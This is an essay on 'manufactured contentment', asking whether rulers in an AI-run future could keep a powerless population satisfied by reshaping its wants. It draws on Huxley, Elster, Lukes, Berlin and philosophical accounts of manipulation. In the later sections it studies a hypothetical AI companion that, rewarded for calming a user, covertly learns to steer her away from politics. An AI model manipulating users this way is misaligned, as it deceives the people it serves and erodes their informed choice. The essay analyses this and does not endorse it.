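# Manufactured Contentment: Whether Rulers Could Satisfy a Powerless Population by Reshaping Its Wants

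## Background: a population with comfort and no power

Manufactured contentment is satisfaction that rulers produce by fitting people's wants to what the rulers are willing to provide. Novelists and philosophers have long worried about it. The worry now extends to a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do nearly all the work, including policing and soldiering, while a few people command those systems and everyone else lives on what those people hand out.

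If machines did the work, good housing, medicine and entertainment could be cheap, and rulers might hand them out generously. They might also issue a welfare guarantee, a standing promise that everyone will have a good life no matter who holds power. But the population would be powerless, meaning that people could not change what their rulers do by voting, withholding their labour, leaving or revolting. No country is fully in this position today, since even the harshest dictatorships have needed workers and guards.

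### Why rulers have had to care what people want

Elections are the most visible way people make rulers attend to them, but an election does little by itself. A president who loses the vote and refuses to leave still needs people to collect taxes, drive trains and clear the streets, and if those people can refuse, they can often force him out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have some explicit control over the state and the economy, such as voting or choosing what to buy. It suggests that a good deal more control comes from the dependence of both on human labour. Wages have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so production mostly follows the tastes of people who work. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, the paper also argues that governments extended schooling and political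 rights in good part because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, a pressure that autocrats feel more weakly.

AI could remove the ways people put pressure on their rulers one by one. A strike works by stopping production, but production continues if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Emigration hurts a ruler only if he needs the workers and taxpayers who leave. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and give less attention to everyone else.

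Revolts have depended on soldiers, who sometimes disobey and whose families a government cannot treat too badly. In July 2024, for example, the Bangladeshi military refused to open fire on protesters, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk. Autonomous weapons that work as intended would not refuse, and automated surveillance might let the police stop a protest before it gathers. Elections could continue, but a ruler with nothing to fear from strikers, taxpayers or his own army would lose little by ignoring the results or by holding votes that decide nothing important.

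Kulveit and colleagues think generous public support could make people's loss of power worse. People who live on state payments and no longer fund the state through their taxes lose leverage over the government, which gains leverage over them.

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody plans for people to lose power. Companies and governments hand one task after another to AI because their competitors do, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, perhaps permanently. In the milder version people stay prosperous while losing their say, and in the harsher one they struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenario's mechanisms and covers a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about power passing to AI systems than about a few humans keeping it, so only their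 explanation of why people's old sources of leverage weaken carries over to a future with human rulers. That explanation is hard to dispute, but how far the weakening would go is less clear. A ruler who still needed ten thousand engineers would have to keep them, and probably their relatives, on his side.

### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose the levers fail, but the rulers still intend to keep their promise of a good life for all. One natural reading of the promise is that people will have what they want. A want, or preference, is a ranking of some states of the world above others, and a person is dissatisfied when the world falls short of the states they rank highly. Changing either the world or the person's wants can close that gap.

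Suppose a man has ten wants, and his circumstances meet seven of them. His rulers can supply the other three, or they can get him to stop wanting them. Either way, every want he has is then met, and he can honestly say so. Preference shaping is deliberately or systematically changing what people want, as opposed to what they get. Manufactured contentment is the result when rulers use preference shaping to reduce people's wants to what is on offer. A guarantee only that everyone's wants will be satisfied permits both methods. But rulers cannot satisfy some wants and remain in power. If one of the man's three unmet wants is to vote his rulers out of office, they can close that gap only by getting him to stop wanting it.

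Wanting less is an old way to seek contentment. The literary scholar John Farrell notes in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) that the ancient Cynics recommended reducing one's desires to be secure in needing little. The Cynics chose to change their own desires, whereas the rulers considered here would change other people's.

### Brave New World

The best-known picture of rulers who cut down their subjects' wants is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). It is set some six centuries in the future, in a World State whose motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". Citizens begin as embryos in bottles, and technicians start fitting them to their future lives before birth. There are five castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom, and the lower the caste, the less oxygen the embryo gets, which stunts the brain. Embryos meant for work in the tropics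 pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels and receive hard X-rays in the cool ones, so that they are born with a horror of cold. The Director of the hatchery explains that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

The conditioning continues after birth. Nurses put eight-month-old Deltas in front of roses and picture books, let them start playing, then set off sirens and run an electric current through the floor. After about two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The planners want them to hate books because reading might undo some of the conditioning. They want them to hate flowers because of an earlier policy, which conditioned the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would use transport to get there. Looking at a primrose costs nothing and creates no work for factories, so the planners switched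 to making them hate the countryside and love country sports, which require elaborate equipment as well as a train ticket. The planners chose both sets of wants for the sake of the economy, and nobody asked which was better for the Deltas.

The State uses sleep-teaching to instill attitudes. Its early experiments failed because they tried to teach facts. A boy could recite a sentence about the Nile being the longest river in Africa and still not know which river was the longest. Sleep-teaching works for moral education because that requires no understanding. Young Betas hear a voice under their pillows telling them how glad they are to be Betas, a hundred and twenty times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months.

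Soma, a drug, makes up for whatever conditioning misses. It brings calm, bliss or sleep, depending on the dose, and leaves no hangover. The plot centers on John, an outsider known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in America and got his education from a volume of Shakespeare. When he tries to free a crowd of Deltas by throwing away their soma ration, they riot. The police spray them with soma vapour and play a recorded appeal to be happy and good. Two minutes later the Deltas are crying and hugging each other.

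The World State rarely punishes anyone. When people become too individual for it, it sends them to islands to live among others like themselves. Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers who govern the planet, tells the would-be writer Helmholtz Watson that this exile is really a reward, and he seems to mean it. He also says it is lucky there are so many islands, since otherwise the State might have had to put its dissenters in the lethal chamber.

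Philosophers still find the book useful because of Mond, a clever man who has read the forbidden books and gave up a career in physics to manage other people's happiness. He says his citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", but he admits that this requires giving up art, science and religion. He concedes that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the State's sensory films, but says nobody can write tragedy in a stable society. Science has to go because a new discovery might upset that stability, and religion because people who stay young and comfortable until they die have no losses for God to console them for.

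In *Brave New World*, Mond cites an experiment to explain why the State doesn't make everyone an Alpha. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with twenty-two thousand Alphas, who fought over who should do the dull jobs. Within six years they were in a civil war that killed nineteen thousand of them. Mond also says more leisure wouldn't help the lower castes, because a four-hour day in Ireland led to unrest and a rise in soma consumption. The novel differs from the AI scenario here, since the World State deliberately rejects labour-saving machinery and keeps its people at work.

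Huxley then leaves Mond and the Savage alone to argue. The Savage says that the citizens' pleasant vices degrade them. Mond replies that they are perfect as happy, hard-working consumers, and that they can be called degraded only by a different standard. The Savage answers, quoting Shakespeare, that a thing's value does not depend only on whether somebody prizes it. Finally he rejects comfort and says he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds the right to be old, hungry, frightened, and sick with typhoid or cancer, all of which the Savage claims.

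Mond's list is a little misleading, because medicine and food can get rid of typhoid and hunger without changing anybody's wants. The World State could cure typhoid and still let the Deltas like roses. It needs conditioning to make the Deltas content with Delta work and to keep them from ever wanting solitude, Shakespeare, or a say in how things are run. Mond's only evidence that stability requires this is his experiments, which Huxley made up. Even within the story, the Cyprus result is weak evidence. The State had already conditioned the settlers to expect Alpha work, so it is not very surprising that they fought over who should sweep the floors.

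Mond's challenge about standards remains. Farrell reads the scene as a standoff between two men who understand each other completely but differ in their basic commitments. He also warns against treating the novel as a simple protest. In essays of the same period, Huxley favoured eugenics and thought that control by an elite might be necessary to save civilisation. None of the novel's rebels is a convincing hero either, and the Savage hangs himself. In a 1946 preface, Huxley faulted the book for giving the Savage no option besides the World State's insanity and his own lunacy. Farrell thinks the impasse is more honest than any third option Huxley could have supplied.

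### Huxley's second thoughts

A generation later, Huxley (1958) says in *Brave New World Revisited* that his prophecies were coming true much sooner than he had expected, and that the odds now favoured something like his World State over the terror of George Orwell's *1984*. He drew on psychology to argue that reward changes behaviour more lastingly than punishment, which only suppresses it for a while. He no longer included the novel's breeding of people to order, which he thought was out of the question for a long time to come, so rulers would have to work on children and adults after birth.

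Aldous Huxley did not think rulers would find it hard to keep a population content with drugs. Nothing quite like soma existed, but American doctors were already writing forty-eight million prescriptions a year for tranquillisers. A dictator would not have to force pills on anyone, because making them available would be enough. Elections, parliaments and supreme courts would remain, but the system beneath them would be "a new kind of non-violent totalitarianism". The law could not easily help people controlled in this way, because they would believe themselves free and, unlike prisoners, would have no detention to ask a court to examine.

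Huxley also thought that people who had given up freedom for comfort would demand their freedom back when rations shrank, and give it up again when rations recovered. If he was right, a welfare guarantee would keep such people content only while supplies lasted, though he expected scientifically trained dictators to manage better than their predecessors had. His forecasts deserve some caution. He saw over-population as the main force pushing the world towards dictatorship, and he called it a safe bet that every over-populated, underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule within twenty years, yet India voted its government out in a 1977 election.

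### What AI adds

The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* have crude tools. They play the same recording to eighty sleeping children, and when the recording fails they rely on soma, a drug that works on everyone alike. AI could let one ruler run the media, the schools and much of people's companionship through systems that adapt to each person. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can supply more affection, patience and understanding than most people ever get from other humans, along with tutoring and therapy on a scale no human profession could match. They expect people to get news and entertainment increasingly through AI intermediaries that select and personalise it, and they mention that AI-assisted drug design might lead to cheap drugs that, like soma, produce pleasant states of mind. Whoever controlled all this could put the same influence behind a child's tutor, a widow's companion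 and the evening news, and could learn from each conversation what moved that person. Whether talking to a machine shifts settled wants, as opposed to opinions or moods, is an empirical question.

### Three accounts of a good life

Would people be living well if rulers had made them content in this way? That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and Huxley's characters can illustrate all three.

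Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Linda, the Savage's mother, spends her last weeks on soma, in a haze of lights, music and perfume. According to hedonism, those weeks make her life better as far as they are pleasant.

Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that their wants are fulfilled. In *Brave New World*, Helmholtz is offered a choice of islands and asks for one with a thoroughly bad climate because he thinks he will write better there. Under the theory, getting the wind and storms he asked for makes his life go better, even if he is cold and wet.

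Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. On this view, a Delta whose nurses taught him to scream at the sight of a book is missing something that would have been good for him, though he will never want it or notice its absence.

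## What it is to change people's wants instead of meeting them

Rulers who want to avoid giving people something can change what those people want in several ways, and an example helps distinguish these methods. Suppose Ruth wants food, medicine, company and a say in government, all equally strongly. Her rulers supply all but the last, so three of her four wants are met. They have promised her a good life and want to raise that number.

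They could give her a vote that counts. That would meet the want. Their other options leave the government exactly as it was.

Rulers could remove Ruth's want for a say in government, perhaps by making politics so tedious for so long that she stops caring who governs. They could replace it, so that she comes to care about a nightly show as much as she once cared about having a say. Or they could leave it alone and add a want for the show, which is easy to satisfy.

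They could also lower her standard of comparison. Ruth used to compare herself with people in a country that votes its governments out. If her news and her teachers get her to compare herself with her grandparents, who went to prison for complaining, an annual questionnaire may start to look like having a say. She would still describe her want in the same words, so the change would be hard to spot.

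Finally, the rulers could hide the alternatives. If Ruth never learns that people anywhere choose their rulers, she may never want a say. It is a little odd to call this changing a want, since she never had one to change. So anyone who accuses the rulers of this is making a claim about what she would have wanted if she had known.

| What the rulers do | Ruth's wants | Wants met | Can she help remove the government? |
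|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | No |
| Grant the say | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Remove the want | 3 | 3 | No |
| Replace it with the show | 4 | 4 | No |
| Add the show | 5 | 4 | No |
| Lower her standard | 4 | 4 | No |
| Hide the alternatives | 3 | 3 | No |
| Trick her into thinking she has a say | 4 | 3, but it feels like 4 | No |

Measured by the share of Ruth's wants that are met, giving her a say and replacing her want for a say with a want for the show get the same score. Adding easy wants raises the score more slowly, to 4 of 5 with one added, 9 of 10 with six, and 19 of 20 with sixteen. She never reaches a full score this way, because she still has her unmet want for a say. Theories of well-being disagree about which of these numbers matters, if any does.

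The example also treats the four wants as separate, and they probably aren't. One reason to want a say in government is that it helps protect one's food and medicine. If Ruth loses that want, her three remaining wants are all met today, but she has also stopped asking for something that might keep them met.

### Deception

Tricking Ruth is different from shaping her wants. Suppose the rulers hold an election, ignore the ballots and announce a winner they picked beforehand. Ruth believes she has a say, so she thinks all four of her wants are met, but only three are.

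If a clerk leaks the real tallies, the deceived Ruth will be furious, because she still wants the thing she now knows she lacks. A Ruth who has lost the want can read the same leak and go back to her show. For a ruler, this is a great advantage of shaping wants over lying, since there are fewer secrets to keep.

Rulers can also use lies to change wants. They might tell Ruth that elections abroad always end in civil war. If she wanted a say mostly to be safe, she will stop wanting it, though she will want safety as much as ever. This counts as preference shaping, but it is fragile, because an accurate report from abroad could make her want a say again.

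### The fox and the grapes

The standard discussion of wants that shrink to fit what is available is *Sour Grapes* (2016), by the philosopher Jon Elster, first published in 1983. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster argues that it is hard to justify giving the fox none by pointing to his preferences, since he thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced he would never get any. Likewise, Ruth's rulers can hardly defend denying her a vote on the ground that she doesn't want one, if she stopped wanting one because they were never going to give it to her.

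Elster calls what happens to the fox adaptive preference formation, a term he uses narrowly. In passages that Lukes (2005) quotes in *Power*, Elster describes it as a causal process that goes on "behind the back" of the person. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it is unpleasant to want what one cannot have, but he does not decide to stop. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's own desires, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers advised, and from learning, where somebody tries a thing and finds that they like it.

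The phrase "adaptive preference" is also useful in a wider sense, for any want that a person forms or drops in response to what is available, whether or not anyone intended the change.

Manufactured contentment doesn't fit neatly on either side of Elster's distinction, because someone else plans the change in a person's wants. Ruth is in much the same position as the fox, but her rulers deliberately reshape her wants, as the monk reshapes his own.

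Elster thought that some states of mind, such as spontaneity, are essentially by-products, meaning that trying to bring them about prevents them. He put the resignation of the ruled in this group, so he found it implausible that rulers could produce it deliberately, though they might profit from it. Lukes replies that it is far from obvious that resignation works this way, and he seems to be right. Friends can throw someone a surprise party that he couldn't throw himself. The attempt usually fails because the person knows he is trying, so if Ruth doesn't know what her rulers are doing, their trying need not prevent her resignation.

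Elster's other warning, that rulers can benefit from people's resignation without having caused it, is harder to dismiss. Lukes agrees that anyone who claims rulers caused it needs evidence.

### Power without a complaint

Lukes himself claims that shaping wants is a form of power, and perhaps the most effective one. He was arguing with political scientists who looked for power in open disputes. Robert Dahl, for instance, studied decisions in New Haven in the 1950s and counted whose proposals won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also stop an issue from ever coming up for a decision. In Ruth's case, the government might vote down her petition for elections or make sure it never comes to a vote. Either way, she knows she is at 3 of 4.

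Lukes thought that both sides still looked for power only where somebody had a complaint. Bachrach and Baratz held that if an observer could find no conflict, open or hidden, he had to presume that people accepted the way things were. Lukes objected that power can keep people from having grievances by shaping what they notice, believe and want until they accept their place. They may be unable to imagine an alternative, or think that the existing order is natural, or believe that God arranged it for their benefit. He called this the "supreme exercise of power", and thought that control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing could do a good deal of it without anything like *Brave New World*.

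One of his main examples is John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women. Mill wrote in 1869 that masters of other slaves had relied on fear, but that men wanted willing obedience from women and had used the whole force of education to get it. Girls learned from their earliest years that the ideal woman submits and lives for others. A woman who believed this would not feel that anyone was keeping her from a profession.

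Lukes adds that nobody has to intend the result. If a broadcaster always renews whichever programmes lead to the fewest complaints about the government, after twenty years its schedule might be very good at making people forget about politics, though no one at the station chose that aim. It therefore makes sense to define preference shaping as changing wants deliberately *or* systematically.

The first of two serious objections to all this is that people who look content may be pretending. The political scientist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and untouchables and found that they deferred to their masters in public and mocked them in private. If Ruth is like them, she still has all four wants and is hiding one. Lukes accepts much of the evidence, but he points out that it comes mostly from societies with harsh, open coercion, and that the same person can fake some attitudes and sincerely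 hold others. Scott himself thought that coercion practically inoculates people against sincere consent. If he was right, people who live in comfort should be easier to win over than serfs were, though Lukes thinks the point is far from obvious.

The other objection is that all upbringing shapes wants, so Lukes needs some way to tell domination from ordinary culture. He answers that shaping wants is domination when it misleads people in a way that works against their real interests. In the 1974 first edition of his book, he proposed identifying those interests by looking at what people choose once they are relatively free of the power in question. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a case that fits, in which members of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, found that traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them quickly stopped seeming so.

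The critic Ted Benton asked how an observer could know that enough of the power had gone, or that some other influence had not taken its place. He also doubted that someone given a completely different upbringing would still be the same person. Lukes partly conceded this. By 2005 he held that what counts as a real interest depends partly on what one is trying to explain, and that no list of such interests will settle every argument. Benton's objection matters most for people whose rulers shaped them from the start, such as Huxley's Deltas, because there are no earlier selves to compare them with. If Ruth stops wanting a say at forty, we can compare her with herself at thirty-nine.

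### Hard cases

By the definition used here, ordinary schooling is preference shaping, because teachers try to make children want to read, share and tell the truth without asking permission first. So calling something preference shaping does not show that it is wrong. Most schooling does not manufacture contentment, however, because it tends to leave children wanting more than they will get. Ruth may have learned to want a say from a history lesson, and that want moved her from 3 of 3 wants met to 3 of 4. A school manufactures contentment when somebody chooses the wants it teaches to match what the rulers are prepared to supply, as Huxley's planners did with the Deltas.

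Pupils' later gratitude cannot separate good schooling from bad, because the most thorough conditioning would produce the most gratitude. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, quotes the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who said that education must work so that the pupil will "later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". But an adult Delta in Huxley's *Brave New World* would also approve of his education.

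Stoic self-discipline looks like an easier case. Suppose Ruth reads Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, decides to stop caring about who governs, and succeeds after years of effort. She now has all 3 of the 3 things she wants, and nobody else changed her wants. But suppose the rulers send a free copy of Epictetus to everyone who asks for a vote. Ruth still does all the work herself, but the rulers picked the book because they were not going to give her the vote, so it seems right to call her contentment at least partly manufactured.

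Even without such a push, Berlin thought people tend to turn inward when the outside world closes to them. He connected the Stoic ideal with the fall of the Greek democracies to Macedon, and saw similar retreats in Rome after the Republic ended and in the German states after the Thirty Years War. He didn't argue for these historical conjectures in detail. If they are right, a sudden fashion for Stoicism among powerless people could be a symptom of their powerlessness even if no ruler had encouraged it.

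Treatment for addiction removes a want, but usually one that the patient wishes she didn't have. If Ruth craves a drug and wants to be rid of the craving, a clinic that cures her meets one want by removing another. But when her rulers remove her want for a say in how she is ruled, they meet none of her wants. It therefore helps to ask whether the person wanted the change, but the answer doesn't settle everything, because rulers can also shape which wants people wish to have. They might teach Ruth to be ashamed of her interest in politics, as if it were an illness, and then open a clinic to treat it.

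Adjustment to disability is probably the change in wants that people most often mistake for sour grapes. A climber loses the use of his legs and for a year wants only to climb again. Five years later he sails, coaches a team and seldom thinks about mountains. His wants have followed what was available to him. But nobody who could have restored the use of his legs chose to change his wants instead, and much of the change is learning, since he tried sailing and found that it was good.

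His case differs from that of wheelchair users in a town that refuses to build ramps and waits for them to stop wanting to go out. Their wants may shrink just as smoothly, but the town could have met those wants and saved money by letting them die. The contrast fits Rousseau's remark, quoted by Berlin, that the nature of things does not madden us, "only ill will does".

### Whether wanting less makes a person free

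Suppose Ruth's rulers have made her stop wanting a say. Is she freer than before, now that nothing prevents her from getting anything she wants?

Isaiah Berlin argues that people do not become freer by giving up every desire that the world might frustrate. He compares them to a man with a wounded leg who, instead of healing the wound, cuts off the leg and trains himself to want nothing that requires one. Berlin calls this a retreat into an "inner citadel". A tyrant can threaten to take a man's property, imprison him or exile his family, but he has no hold on someone who has stopped caring about all of these. Berlin accepts that such self-denial can be a source of integrity and serenity.

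Berlin was attacking a definition of freedom that he found in Mill, the ability to do what one wishes. By that definition, people can become freer either by removing obstacles or by giving up wishes. But then a tyrant who conditions his subjects to drop their old wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them has liberated them. Berlin thinks this is plainly false and calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". So the definition must be wrong, and Ruth's freedom has to depend on what she could do if she chose to, whether or not she wants to do it. If it depended on her wishes, she would become completely free on the day she stopped caring about elections, even though she still couldn't vote.

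The definition gives even stranger results when a person has no wants left. If Ruth's rulers removed all four of her wants, she would be at 0 of 0, and nothing could frustrate her. Berlin concludes that, on this view, only death makes a person perfectly safe from frustration.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has taken Berlin's argument further than Berlin wanted to. Suppose I have a choice between two doors, A and B, and B is shut. According to Berlin, I can't make myself free by coming to prefer A, so both doors must be open. Now suppose a doorkeeper can shut B whenever he likes and is inclined to, but I flatter him into leaving it open. Pettit finds the idea that I could free myself this way as absurd as the idea that I could free myself by wanting less. He concludes that a free person must have no such doorkeeper.

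Berlin says it is perfectly conceivable that a liberal-minded despot would leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. On Pettit's view, his subjects are not free however much he allows them, since he could always change his mind. This difference matters a great deal for a welfare guarantee.

The two cases may not be alike, because talking myself into preferring A leaves door B shut, while flattering the doorkeeper gets him to open it. A defender of Berlin can say that the flatterer has gained some freedom by degrading means, and that his position is bad because it is humiliating and insecure. Pettit's side will answer that a door is not open in the way that matters if it stays open only while I keep flattering the doorkeeper. They disagree about what freedom is, and the story of the doors probably can't settle that alone. But the two cases are connected in practice. Flattery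 is most convincing when it is sincere, so people who depend on a ruler's goodwill have a reason to start wanting what he would like them to want.

Defenders of inner freedom will say that Berlin has looked at only half the subject, because a person can have every option open and still not run her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes someone who is unfree in this sense because he can't control a passion he would rather be rid of. Berlin himself mentions Sophocles, who, according to Plato, said that old age had freed him from love as if from a cruel master. If that is a real liberation, losing a desire can sometimes make a person freer, and Epictetus may have been freer than a master ruled by his appetites.

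This view has some merit, and Berlin doesn't deny that the experience is real. He worries about what happens when rulers adopt the idea. Once they claim to know a person's true self better than she does, they can describe anything they do to her as freeing that self. Ruth's rulers could say they had freed her from a passion for politics that was only making her miserable.

But the inner-freedom tradition has a good answer to such rulers. In the version that comes from Kant, freedom means obeying a law one gives oneself, and Berlin concludes that conditioning people denies what makes them human. Ruth might be free in this sense if she argued herself out of wanting a say, but not if her rulers conditioned her out of wanting it, even if she felt exactly the same in both cases.

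A thorough Stoic also stops caring about everything a ruler could take away, including food and company, and so becomes very hard to threaten. But manufactured contentment removes only the wants that rulers refuse to meet, so Ruth still wants her food, medicine, company and nightly show, and her rulers can threaten to cut off any of these.

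## When shaping people's wants is manipulation

Hardly anyone objects to all preference shaping, since it includes ordinary schooling. When people do object, they usually call it manipulation, which roughly means influence that works through neither open force nor a person's informed reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. This matters in practice because rulers who had promised not to manipulate anyone could look for a method that the definition doesn't cover.

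### Four cases

Suppose a state gives every child an AI tutor that never says anything false. Daniel's tutor teaches him about elections that led to civil wars, politicians who took bribes, and the long hours that ancient Athenians spent in meetings. It leaves out the countries where a government lost an election and gave up power peacefully. By sixteen, Daniel does not want to vote.

Ruth, who still wants a say in government, has an AI companion. When she complains that officials closed her clinic without asking anyone, the companion sympathises and then asks about her sister's new baby. It responds in a similar way whenever she brings up politics. She goes to bed feeling better, and after three years she rarely gets angry about how the country is run.

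The rulers also offer adults a course of conditioning that removes their interest in politics. In the brochure, they explain how the course works and admit that people are easier to govern afterwards. Ruth's neighbour Tom thinks it over for a month and signs up.

Finally, nurses in a state nursery condition babies to feel bored and uneasy whenever they hear people discussing who should be in charge. The babies have no views about government yet, so the nurses don't remove or replace any existing want.

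### What makes an influence manipulative

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons. He could try ten other tactics, including exaggeration, guilt, nagging, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment. People would call most of these manipulation, so a good definition should cover most of them.

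The popular idea that manipulation bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad. If it means bypassing deliberation entirely, it covers hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined (which probably doesn't work that way), but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya can still deliberate through all of them. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers gruesome warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview.

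Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. This trickery account explains why Iago is a manipulator, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account is harder to apply to a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager hasn't tricked anybody. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulators must try to induce an attitude that they themselves regard as faulty or one that really is faulty.

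Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but refusing is awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it explains some manipulation. Noggle has more recently tried to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both induce mistakes. Othello's mistake is a false belief, and the nagged parent's is giving in against his better judgment.

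Many people who study technology define manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which works on definitions for a legal ban on manipulative AI, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

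The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives several examples of manipulation in the open. In one, taken from Moti Gorin, a man competes for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding that he wants her to relapse, and eventually she does. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's vanity would stop being a manipulator when she saw through him, even though he had behaved in the same way.

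Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who sees the pressure and gives in either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or chose freely for bad reasons. That might be right about some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe about the alcoholic. Her rival never threatened her, and what she suffered seems worse than hearing a bad argument.

Klenk's view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. A parent who says "because I'm your mother" may well have good reasons, but she isn't trying to reveal them. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he stopped using the word "carelessness" because it made people think of lazy manipulators rather than clever schemers. A ruler could spend years perfecting a curriculum and still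 be careless in this sense, if he would have used any method that worked.

In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) suggests defining manipulation more broadly, as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This covers most trickery and most hidden influence, and it seems to cover the alcoholic's rival too. But people can disagree about what respect requires, so the definition probably works best for cases that are already fairly clear.

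### The tutor, the companion and the course

The table gives what seems the most natural reading of each account, though someone could argue with several of the entries.

| Manipulation is | Tutor | Companion | Course | Nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing faulty attitudes | Yes, if Daniel's picture of elections is skewed | Yes, if Ruth's anger was justified | Only if it is a fault not to care who governs | Only if it is a fault not to care who governs |
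| Applying pressure | No | No | Only if refusing has a cost | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but so is a lullaby |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but so is much parenting |
| Failing to respect reflective choice | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |

The tutor is manipulative by most of the accounts, although it never lies. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein counts hiding crucial information as trickery. Selecting what people see can also be used to change their moods. In 2012, as Sunstein describes in *Manipulation*, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether the emotions they expressed would change.

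But every history teacher leaves out nearly everything that happened, so selecting facts can't be wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong seems to depend on what the tutor's makers select for. If they would have dropped any fact that made pupils want to vote, they are manipulators on Klenk's account. If they sincerely believe that elections are usually a disaster, they are harder to judge. They count as honest teachers on a trickery account that uses the influencer's own standards, but can still count as manipulators on one that uses objective standards.

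A good friend might also change the subject when Ruth was upset, and doing so for one evening would be kind, but her companion does it every evening while the clinic stays closed. On the trickery account, the companion manipulates her if she is calmer than the situation warrants, so judging the companion requires judging the government too.

The companion may do this without being told to. To handle such cases, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of machine manipulation could use. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, though they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Its influence is covert to the extent that people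 don't know how it is trying to change them. On one definition they discuss, the influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

Suppose engineers reward the companion whenever Ruth ends a conversation calm. It can't reopen the clinic, so it has an incentive to distract her. If it reliably works out which topics will distract her, it has intent in the sense that Carroll and colleagues describe. They also note that a system has more opportunities to manipulate people when it optimises over a long period. A thousand chats about the baby might end Ruth's interest in politics, even though a single one won't. Her rulers could truthfully say that they never asked for this, but that would be a poor excuse if they had noticed what was happening and liked the result.

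The accounts disagree most about Tom's course. The conditioning bypasses his reason, but he used his reason to choose it, and nobody hid anything from him. Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion rather than manipulation, because he knew about the influence and meaningfully assented to it. If he had known about it but not assented, they would call it coercion.

Much then depends on the word "meaningfully". Tom's rulers supply his house, his food and his medicine. If people who decline the course wait longer for a flat, the rulers are putting pressure on him. Even if they never penalise anyone, Tom may sign up because, like the patient who takes the drug, he doesn't want to disappoint someone he depends on. So consent from a powerless person deserves some suspicion even when the brochure is honest. Still, some people find politics miserable and would take the course in a democracy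 too, and it is hard to see how the rulers have manipulated them.

### The nursery

The babies are a hard case for nearly every account of manipulation. On a strict reading of "bypassing reason", the nurses clearly manipulate them, because conditioning produces reactions without deliberation. But philosophers have moved away from that reading because it doesn't count guilt trips and nagging as manipulation, and the accounts that replaced it often assume that the victim already has a mind of her own to interfere with.

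Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks that a manipulator exploits our ability to act on reasons to make us respond to them badly, and a baby doesn't have that ability yet. Under Robert Goodin's test, manipulation goes against the victim's presumed will, and a baby has no will on the subject of government. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do, and babies have no initial inclinations about voting. Rulers who promised not to manipulate anyone in these senses would therefore have a strong reason to shape people's wants in infancy, when doing so would not break the promise.

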